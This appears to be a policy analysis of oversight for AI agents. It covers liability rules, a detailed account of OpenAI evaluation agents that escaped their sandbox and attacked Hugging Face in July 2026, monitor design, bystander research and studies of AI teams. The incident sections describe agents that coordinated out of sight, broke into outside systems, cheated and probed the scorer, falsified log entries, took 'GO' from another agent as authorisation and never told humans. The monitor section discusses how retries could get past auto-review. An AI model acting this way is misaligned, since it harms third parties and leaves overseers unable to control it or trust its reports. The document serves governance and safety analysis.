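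The White House has obtained voluntary commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against.

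Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC can enforce voluntary commitments against companies that break them. But a company can limit the risk of enforcement by promising little, and the commitments don't bind the thousands of firms that only deploy agents.

### Paying afterwards or complying beforehand

A firm that has to pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to install checks without a regulator telling it which ones. Suppose that a check costs c a year and would prevent a loss of L, which otherwise has a probability p of happening each year. Let q be the chance that the firm is actually made to pay if the loss happens, and A the most that it could pay before going bankrupt. A firm that cares only about money will install the check if:

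c < p × q × (the smaller of L and A)

Suppose a nightly copy of the retailer's orders, kept with another company, costs $3,000 a year. Without it, there is a 1% chance each year that an agent destroys the orders and costs other people $500,000. If the retailer would certainly have to pay in full, its expected bill is $5,000 a year, so the copy is worth buying. If the people who lose money could prove their case only half the time, the expected bill falls to $2,500, and the retailer saves money by going without the copy. It also saves money by going without if it has only $200,000 to pay with, because its expected bill is then $2,000. In each case, the copy would prevent $5,000 of expected harm a year.

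The main strength of liability is that it uses what the firm knows. Regulators won't know about the storage volume called "reports-old", but the retailer can find out what it contains. Liability also covers dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was passed, and it doesn't require a small firm to buy a check that is pointless for the work it does.

However, agents make some of liability's weaknesses worse. Organisations that never notice an intrusion will not sue, which pushes q towards zero. An agent can also cause a loss far larger than a small firm could pay. And if an agent oversteps without harming anyone, L is zero and the firm owes no damages, even though the same behaviour might be disastrous next time.

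Courts also have to decide which excuses to accept. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's Product Liability Directive may be more forgiving. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will, and questioned whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the loss. Examining prevention gives developers a better incentive, since every developer can truthfully say that it didn't want its agent to escape. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

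Rules set in advance don't depend on a victim noticing the harm or a defendant being able to pay for it. But legislators have to know which checks are worth requiring and keep up with the technology. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months before they took effect. A firm may also do only what a rule demands, for example by appointing a human overseer who approves everything.

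Rules seem best for the few checks that nearly every firm needs and that help the other layers work: logs, incident reports, isolation of dangerous tests, and a person with the authority to stop an agent. Logs and reports also make liability more effective by making it more likely that a firm at fault will have to pay. Liability is better suited to choices that depend on the firm's own systems, such as which accounts an agent may use or how long to keep deleted data. The case for rules in advance is much stronger where the possible loss is far more than the firm could ever pay, as it may be for a developer testing a model that can break into other companies.

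### When several firms' agents interact

Liability becomes harder to apply when agents hand work to each other. For example, the retailer's agent, built by one company, might send a second company's agent a request to free storage space. That agent might then pass the job to a third company's agent, which deletes "reports-old". The first agent never mentioned deletion, the second treated the volume as disposable, and the third followed its instructions.

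Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that current law assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it to act. Here nobody chose this combination of agents, because the first agent put it together while it was working. She identifies trouble for several established doctrines:

- Product liability has rules for makers of components, but they assume that somebody selected the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it had never heard of.
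- An employer is liable for what its employees do within their authority. That authority is hard to trace through a chain of agents from different companies.
- Several wrongdoers can share liability for one harm, but the person suing has to show what each contributed. Without a record of what passed between the agents, that may be close to impossible.

AB 316 doesn't solve this problem, since it stops each company from blaming its AI but not from blaming the other two. The retailer's customers are better placed than Srinivasan's argument might suggest, because they have a contract with the retailer and can often bring a claim against it. The problem is worst for strangers harmed by the chain of agents, and for the retailer when it tries to recover its money from the companies behind the other agents.

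Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity so that its log entries could be traced to a company. Much of the technology exists or is under development. The OpenTelemetry project has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and NIST, the American standards agency, is working on agent identity. No law yet requires firms to use this technology.

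Logs would show what happened, but a court would still need a rule for deciding who pays, and Srinivasan lists three. Suppose the deletion costs the retailer $300,000, and a court finds the three companies 50%, 30% and 20% at fault. Under proportional liability, they owe $150,000, $90,000 and $60,000, and if the company that owes $150,000 is bankrupt, the retailer loses that amount. Under joint and several liability, the retailer can collect the whole $300,000 from either of the other two, which then has to recover its partners' shares from them. Under the third rule, the court presumes that the developer of the agent that coordinated the work is mainly responsible unless it can prove otherwise.

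Joint and several liability protects the victim best and gives each company a reason to be careful about which other agents its agent works with. But it could make a small toolmaker pay for a far larger company's mistake, which might drive useful specialists out of the market. A presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is liable is easier to apply when the logs are poor, and that developer can at least restrict which other agents its agent calls. But the developer may know nothing about the retailer's storage, so the presumption should no longer apply if the developer shows that the retailer granted access that no sensible firm would have granted.

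## What each layer saw in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

All the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which had trained the models, chosen the runtime checks and deployed the agents. Responsibility for stopping them therefore doesn't have to be traced through several firms. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack but did not keep the agents switched off after any of them.

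The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but they could all reach a shared internal store of software packages, where agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving notes for each other. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

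### The chances to stop the agents

The table combines the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Layer | What it noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Deploying firm | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | Runtime check, then deploying firm | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network, and on-call staff traced it to agents using the board | Staff advised that the run need not stop |
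| 5–7 July | Deploying firm | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the package store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed tests |
| 8–13 July | Model | Many agents recognised that they were outside their task | A few declined to take part, but none told a person |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Its own monitoring flagged an intrusion | It shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
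| 19 July | Runtime check, then deploying firm | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 | Staff began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Deploying firm | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, one team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet, but the leaders of the July response were still unaware of the message board. OpenAI has not explained what the team did with this information.

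The alert of 27 June was a better chance to stop the agents, because the on-call staff correctly identified the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that they decided the evaluation could continue. The agents had gained administrator access to the package store only the day before, and they kept it for more than a week. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons, but signs of hacking may have looked normal in a test of hacking.

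The agents' traffic then overloaded the store, which failed late on 4 July. This time the responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weakness they had found. OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But the response leaders didn't understand what the agents' communication meant, although on-call staff had traced an alert to the message board eight days earlier.

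Rebuilding the store happened to erase the board, but it did not change the agents' dispositions. Some agents OpenAI launched after the 7 July restart ran on a model it had trained while the earlier board existed. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

OpenAI reports no alert in the eleven days between then and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. When an alert came, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and extended their control of OpenAI's research systems.

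OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter OpenAI account published the same day, says the signals "should have". The second wording fits the record better because the staff who handled the June alert already had the central fact.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face caught the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together revealed the attack. The agents had first extracted data from its servers early on Saturday 11 July and spread through its systems over the weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests weekend cover was a weakness.

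Luck also helped weaken the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once. All eleven agents that the outside investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators think an external process killed the agents, but they don't know what it was. The attack had therefore lost much of its force more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

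Hugging Face then had to work out what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety guardrails, runtime checks meant to hinder attackers, blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours.

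Hugging Face could close its own systems but could not stop the agents at their source, because it didn't know whose they were. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI discovered, and an OpenAI address appeared in Hugging Face's records of the attack.

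By 16 July Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. Public authorities did not help stop it, and the European Commission's inquiries came later.

### What the agents knew

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Few of those that did refused to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

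Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject those answers. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

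Many agents also recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues often saw such statements, but they checked samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts and give no overall rate.

A few agents refused to take part, including one that saw others gaining access to Hugging Face's servers and called this "clearly unethical". In another case, an agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

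OpenAI also describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, because its instructions covered the test's target and not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A developer would want an agent to pause for approval, but this approval came from an agent that had no authority to give it.

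Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, less than half of one percent, and none of them reported it to a human. Some thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it, since the test had no human user to tell. One agent that found a private key called for urgent containment, but sent the message to the board.

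A button for reporting problems to staff would remove one of these obstacles. It might not have changed much here, because the agents that mentioned having no way to report problems didn't look for one, and nearly all the others never considered reporting.

### What the outside investigators could check

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. It could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

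The investigators' terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked, so the only published account of why staff missed or dismissed the warnings in May, June and July is OpenAI's own. The investigators also could not question the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July.

On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them enough transcripts to cover a little over 90%. They discovered only with this additional access that agents had falsified entries in their own records. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small tests.

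OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two accounts may refer to different logs. If they refer to the same logs, a monitor could also receive false information, so this needs to be settled before anyone relies on a monitor that reads them.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

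METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such access would help explain the agents' behaviour, but to learn why the on-call staff let the run continue, investigators would also need to interview the staff and read their messages.

Another gap is the exact prompt, which OpenAI left out of its report, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues say the prompt included an instruction to agents to use only one specified weakness. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell how clearly it stated which systems were off limits, and that clarity mattered a great deal in Anthropic's replays.

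### Would OpenAI's present monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says that one of its current checks, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, would have caught the early activity and paged the company's security team "more than a day" before the breach. Another current check, auto-review, uses a second model to examine actions that need elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

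The claim about the reasoning monitor is plausible for this incident because the agents wrote openly about cheating and made little effort to hide their reasoning. Before July, OpenAI used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations.

However, OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the claim may have the same weakness as the test of the production prompt that it ran after the incident. The outside investigators also benefited from hindsight. Their first search for deception missed the falsified records, and they added a search for tampering only after follow-up work had revealed some examples.

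A monitor can also read the right passage and misjudge it. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer partly excused the agent because the message board had approved the submission. If OpenAI's monitor has the same weakness, it could miss cases where an agent has rationalised its misconduct.

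The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert "more than a day" earlier means some time before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been reaching the internet for two days and had broken into an application that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud service. An alert could therefore fit OpenAI's claim and still have come too late for that organisation. An alert also does not stop a run, as the one on 27 June showed.

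The claim about auto-review is harder to assess, because "most" could describe a miss rate of 5% or 45%. Auto-review's value also depends on what happens after it flags an action. Suppose it misses 20% of dangerous actions and an attack needs five of them. If its misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so ending the run at the first flag would stop nearly every attack. But if a flag only blocks one action, the agent can try another version. If each try has a 20% chance of passing, the agent would need five tries on average for each step, and hundreds of agents sharing results could find a working version quickly.

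Replaying old actions can't show which of these would happen, because the recorded agents never had to respond to a block. Auto-review might also have missed the first warning signs, because it examines requests for elevated permissions and the agents built their original message board with credentials OpenAI had given them.

OpenAI published no false-alarm rate for either check. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert on one run in a thousand, a batch of 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms. A convincing test would mix ordinary runs with incidents OpenAI had not studied, such as those at Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute. Someone outside the company should count the misses and the false alarms.

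### Detection or authority

OpenAI needed better detection in the eleven days after 8 July, when the reasoning monitors were off and no other alert reached staff. But at the earlier warnings, in late May and on 27 June, people noticed what the agents were doing and the work continued, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

It is less clear whether the on-call staff lacked the authority to stop the run on 27 June. OpenAI says they "advised" that there was no need to stop it, which may mean that somebody else had the final decision. It has since promised to clarify who can pause a run, which suggests that people were unsure. But the staff at least misjudged what they saw, and even with full authority they would have let the run continue if they thought it was harmless.

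In early July responders clearly had the authority to act, because they shut down a service that much of the research environment used. But they treated the incident only as a software fault, when it was also evidence about the agents. The most important mistake was the decision to restart, which somebody approved on 7 July without knowing that agents from separate tests had been working together.

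The delay on 19 July had a different cause. Staff had an alert and could stop the runs, as they later did, but they first spent hours finding out what the alert meant while the agents kept working.

### The 30-minute rule and the new decision rights

OpenAI's main remedy for such delays is to make pausing the default when staff can't rule out one of the most severe alerts. Previously, the agents kept running unless somebody made a case for stopping them. These alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

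The standard should be so strict because most pauses will cost far less than a break-in at another company. If a pause costs C and would prevent harm worth H when the alert is real, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability that the alert is real exceeds C ÷ H. With invented figures of $50,000 for a pause and $5 million for a break-in, that threshold is 1%, so staff who were 98% sure of a false alarm should still pause.

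If a page had gone out at 12:03 on 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. On 11 July, the rule would have been too slow if the first alert had come with the breach, because agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board within 26 minutes of it. The rule could have prevented the breach only if an earlier sign had triggered it, such as the agents' first internet access after the restart, more than three days before.

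The rule therefore depends on which alerts count as severe. OpenAI is drawing up triggers that set a response for each level of severity. They will cover attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to bypass other companies' security. By that standard, what staff found on 27 June should have led to a serious response. But staff could still dismiss such an alert as a false alarm because a hacking test is supposed to involve hacking. To prevent this, the rule should require staff to check whether the agent has left its mandate, not just whether the activity has an innocent source.

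OpenAI is also deciding which teams must respond to an incident and who has the authority to pause or end the work, isolate systems, tell affected companies and approve a restart. The authority to approve a restart deserves as much care as the authority to stop. A requirement on 7 July to ask the May and June observers what they had seen might have prevented the attack without any new technology.

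People with the authority to stop a run also need a way to do it. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July but did not halt all training and use of the research model until 25 July. It found and shut down another version on 29 July. It is now building a tool to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It also plans to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Automatic shutdown would remove the kind of delay that lost five and a half hours on 19 July, but it would still depend on the kind of judgement that failed on 27 June, because somebody has to decide in advance which alerts will trigger it.

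## How shared duty weakens each layer

PocketOS waited two days for its data partly because a support engineer at Railway thought somebody else was already working on the ticket. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility: each party does less, and so becomes less reliable, when others could also act. Correlation between checks is a different problem, in which two checks miss the same action because it is hard for both to detect. Multiplying miss rates doesn't account for diffusion, because it treats each rate as fixed however many checks there are.

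### Bystanders on an intercom and in the street

The classic evidence comes from Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students at New York University sat alone in separate rooms and discussed personal problems over an intercom. One of the speakers then seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. All the other voices each student heard were recordings, and the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. Among students who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes after the fit began. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

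The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students, so the 31% is four people), but later experiments have replicated the effect well. Darley and Latané suggested that it occurs because listeners share the duty to help, share any blame for not helping, and can each assume that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. The engineer at Railway wrongly made that last assumption.

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had not decided against helping but were still undecided when the experiment ended. Students in the larger groups said the other listeners had not affected what they did, but the results contradict this. A firm therefore can't find out whether its teams rely on each other just by asking them.

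The victim cares whether anyone helps. If n listeners each help with probability P, independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For five listeners at 31% each, that is 84% by the time the voice cut out, practically the same as for a single listener. The four extra people also made help slower. After 45 seconds, the chance that the victim had been helped was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

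Real crowds can do much better. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 public conflicts filmed by surveillance cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster (*Would I be Helped?*, 2020). They counted as an intervention anything a bystander did that might calm the conflict or help the victim, such as gesturing for peace, pulling an aggressor away or consoling the person attacked. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.10, so odds of 10 to 1 would become 11 to 1.

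The two studies are compatible. An average of 16 people watched each conflict and fewer than four stepped in, so most bystanders did nothing, even though the victim usually got help. People in a street can also see whether anyone else has acted, which Darley and Latané's students could not. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies and could even reverse.

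The parties who could stop an AI agent are usually more like the students. The retailer's security staff can't see whether the cloud provider has noticed an odd deletion request, and neither knows what the model's developer is doing. The harm is also much less obvious than a fight. And when an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, someone who steps in later will be too late to prevent the damage.

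### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes this kind of situation as a game. Suppose N parties all notice the retailer's agent preparing to delete last year's orders. Any of them can stop it by giving up c, perhaps an hour of an engineer's time. If anyone does, every party gains b, which is more than c. They all choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices.

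A party that acts always ends up with b − c. A party that holds back gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 parties acts, and nothing otherwise. Let v be the probability that each party acts. Holding back is then worth b × [1 − (1 − v)ᴺ⁻¹] on average. If acting were worth more than that, everybody would act, and then each could safely hold back. If it were worth less, nobody would act, and then each would want to. When the parties are all alike, the only stable value of v makes the two choices equally good:

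b − c = b × [1 − (1 − v)ᴺ⁻¹]

This simplifies to (1 − v)ᴺ⁻¹ = c/b, so each party holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). Raising that to the power N gives the probability that they all do:

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If acting costs a quarter of what a catch is worth, the results are as follows.

| Parties able to act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
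| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |

A single party always acts, because nobody else will. As more parties join, the chance that nobody acts rises towards 25%. Adding parties also doesn't raise each one's expected payoff, which stays at b − c, the same as if it always did the job itself.

The formula predicts individual behaviour better than group outcomes. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as the theory predicts. But once groups passed a certain size, the chance that nobody volunteered fell and could reach zero, according to Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*. Guha also describes an experiment by Healy and Pate in which volunteering cost a quarter of the benefit. People volunteered 51% of the time in pairs and 26% of the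 time in groups of six. If they decided independently, nobody would have volunteered in about 24% of pairs and 17% of groups of six, compared with the 6% and 19% the formula predicts. The much higher figure for pairs is worrying for a developer and a deploying firm that each expect the other to act.

Campos-Mercade's version of the game, which Guha summarises, is closer to both bystander studies because people choose how soon to help as well as whether to help. As the group grows, each person helps less often and later, but the victim becomes more likely to get help eventually. Late help may be good enough in a street argument that lasts three minutes, but it is often worthless when an agent is copying a salary table, so the intercom result at 45 seconds is probably the better warning.

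Guha's own explanation is that some people assume the worst and therefore always act. This helps only if the others don't expect too many such people. In one of Guha's examples, the cost of acting is a tenth of the benefit, and everyone else expects one person in five to always act when only one in ten does. In a group of six, the others then stop volunteering altogether, and the chance that nobody acts is 40%, compared with about 6% in the standard game. The retailer could similarly relax its own checks because it wrongly believes that the cloud provider reviews every deletion.

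Assigning the duty to one party removes the game's assumptions that the parties are interchangeable and have to guess who will act. If everyone knows that the data team must stop the agent, and the others leave it to them, the team gets b − c by acting and nothing by not acting, so it acts. If the team also incurs a penalty f whenever it fails to act, and f is more than c, it does best by acting even when it suspects that somebody else will.

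Assigning the duty to one party doesn't ensure that the party will act. It also has to notice the problem, have a switch that works, and gain more from stopping the agent than it loses by doing so. If the agent is breaking into a stranger's computers, the firm running it may gain very little from stopping it, and might not act even if no one else could. In that case, the firm's incentive to act has to come mostly from the penalty.

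### When more guards give less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials moved to put more guards around nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, and identified three ways extra protection can backfire. Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of them in *How a System Backfires* (2008).

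One problem is common-mode error, in which an added part introduces a fault that can disable the whole system. A second aircraft engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, an extra guard could be working for the attackers. With AI agents, the added part could be a reviewing model that needs access to all the retailer's files to judge whether an action is in scope. An attacker who gained control of the reviewer would also get the payroll data.

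Shared duty can also lead to shirking, Sagan's term for guards who relax because other guards are on duty. It can lead to overcompensation too, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks. Something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute, which left out an instruction against social engineering because it trusted alignment training.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance but showed how much Sagan's conclusion depends on one assumption. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and every guard added takes 15 percentage points from the effectiveness of each. Bunn changed this so that every added guard leaves each of them 85% as effective as before. The formula for the listeners then gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds:

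| Guards | Each addition takes 15 points from everyone | Each addition leaves everyone 85% as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The collapse at six guards comes entirely from the subtraction. Bunn found his own version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think that individual guards become useless after the first few. The results for Darley and Latané's students fall between the two columns. By the same formula, the chance of help before the voice cut out was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five.

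Extra guards can also make each other more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected a larger force to be more willing to stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical step, so that one traitor can't act alone. Likewise, an engineer who is the only one to notice an odd alert may hesitate to halt an expensive run, but may find it easier if a colleague agrees.

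Ghaffarzadegan summarises other critics' objections. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since a single guard may not be able to do the whole job. Carroll was closer to Sagan and thought the main effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe.

Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of Sagan's mechanisms. Common-mode error made security fall as managers hired more guards, because the capacity to supervise the guards didn't grow with their number. Shirking wasted effort and made security fall further. Overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself but left the system more exposed to a decline. Because Ghaffarzadegan built the model mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are coherent and could produce the effect, but it doesn't show that real guards behave this way.

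Bunn suggested getting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Similarly, a firm could stage out-of-scope actions by an agent at unannounced times and tell the engineer on call in half of the cases that a second team is also watching. It could then compare how long the engineer takes to stop the agent with and without that message.

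*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan and Bunn wrote later, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities, and advises managers not to assume that adding guards automatically increases security. This claim is more modest than Sagan's warning and better supported. It also applies to the layers around an AI agent, since each one needs evidence that it improves the whole system.

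### How defences decay unnoticed

In his 1997 paper on safety as a hierarchy, Rasmussen argued that overlapping defences tend to wear away over time when people are under pressure to cut costs, even if nobody is lazy or assumes that somebody else will act. A person who relaxes one defence sees the money or time saved but no bad effect, because the other defences still hold. People elsewhere in the organisation make similar savings for equally sensible reasons. How safe each saving is depends on what the others have done, which none of them can see. Rasmussen thought that this kind of drift, rather than a coincidence of independent faults, caused accidents such as those at Bhopal and Chernobyl.

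Experience is a poor guide to whether a check is needed. Suppose that the retailer's agents attempt ten seriously harmful actions a year, and that three independent checks each miss one in ten. The chance of a year without an accident is 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. If an engineer switches off one check because of its false alarms, the chance is still 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, so the engineer will probably see no accident that year and conclude that the check was unnecessary. If somebody else then drops a second check to save money, the chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, but even then a year without an accident would not be unusual.

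Defence in depth therefore hides the information people need to maintain it. A firm can recover some of it by recording what each check would have done with an action, even when an earlier check blocked that action. If the reviewing model used to flag nine in ten of the deletions that the access limits blocked, and now flags only five in ten, something has gone wrong with the model, and the firm can find out before the access limits fail.

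Rasmussen's argument supports overlapping layers rather than fewer defences, as long as somebody tests each layer separately. A firm with only one check will learn quickly when it fails, but it will learn from an accident. Separate testing adds to a firm's costs, however, and a firm under pressure will be tempted to cut it.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent splits up a job and others do the parts. Developers train and test most models as single agents, so their good behaviour may not carry over to a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client with an aim, such as raising a bank's profits, that had led a real company into trouble with an American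 federal agency. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics. The researchers scored the proposals' ethics by how well they fitted Anthropic's published principles for its models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' work less ethical (0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1).

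In the transcripts, agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no answer, and other agents then stopped writing to them. In one run of the recommender task, an agent devised an article ranking method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method itself, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may discourage agents from checking their own work.

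With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly vanished on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed as large as before on the recommender task. There was little or no gap in most comparisons using OpenAI's models, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the teamwork instructions.

Several of the same researchers looked for the cause and for remedies in a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). (This is Siddarth Srinivasan, not the legal scholar Anita Srinivasan.) Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In the sepsis task, the team's program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with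 sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

Most set-ups ran about 30 times on each of five models. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, in the share of sepsis cases the programs caught, compared with an ordinary team's programs on the same model.

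| Model | Team with a group chat | Team with a safety lead | Team with a safety document | Team with both lead and document | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54 | +79 | +54 | +84 | +60 |
| Opus 4.7 | +16 | +23 | +16 | +29 | +36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | +38 | +7 | +36 | +35 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | +16 | +5 | +19 | +1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6 | −1 | +11 | +11 | +5 |

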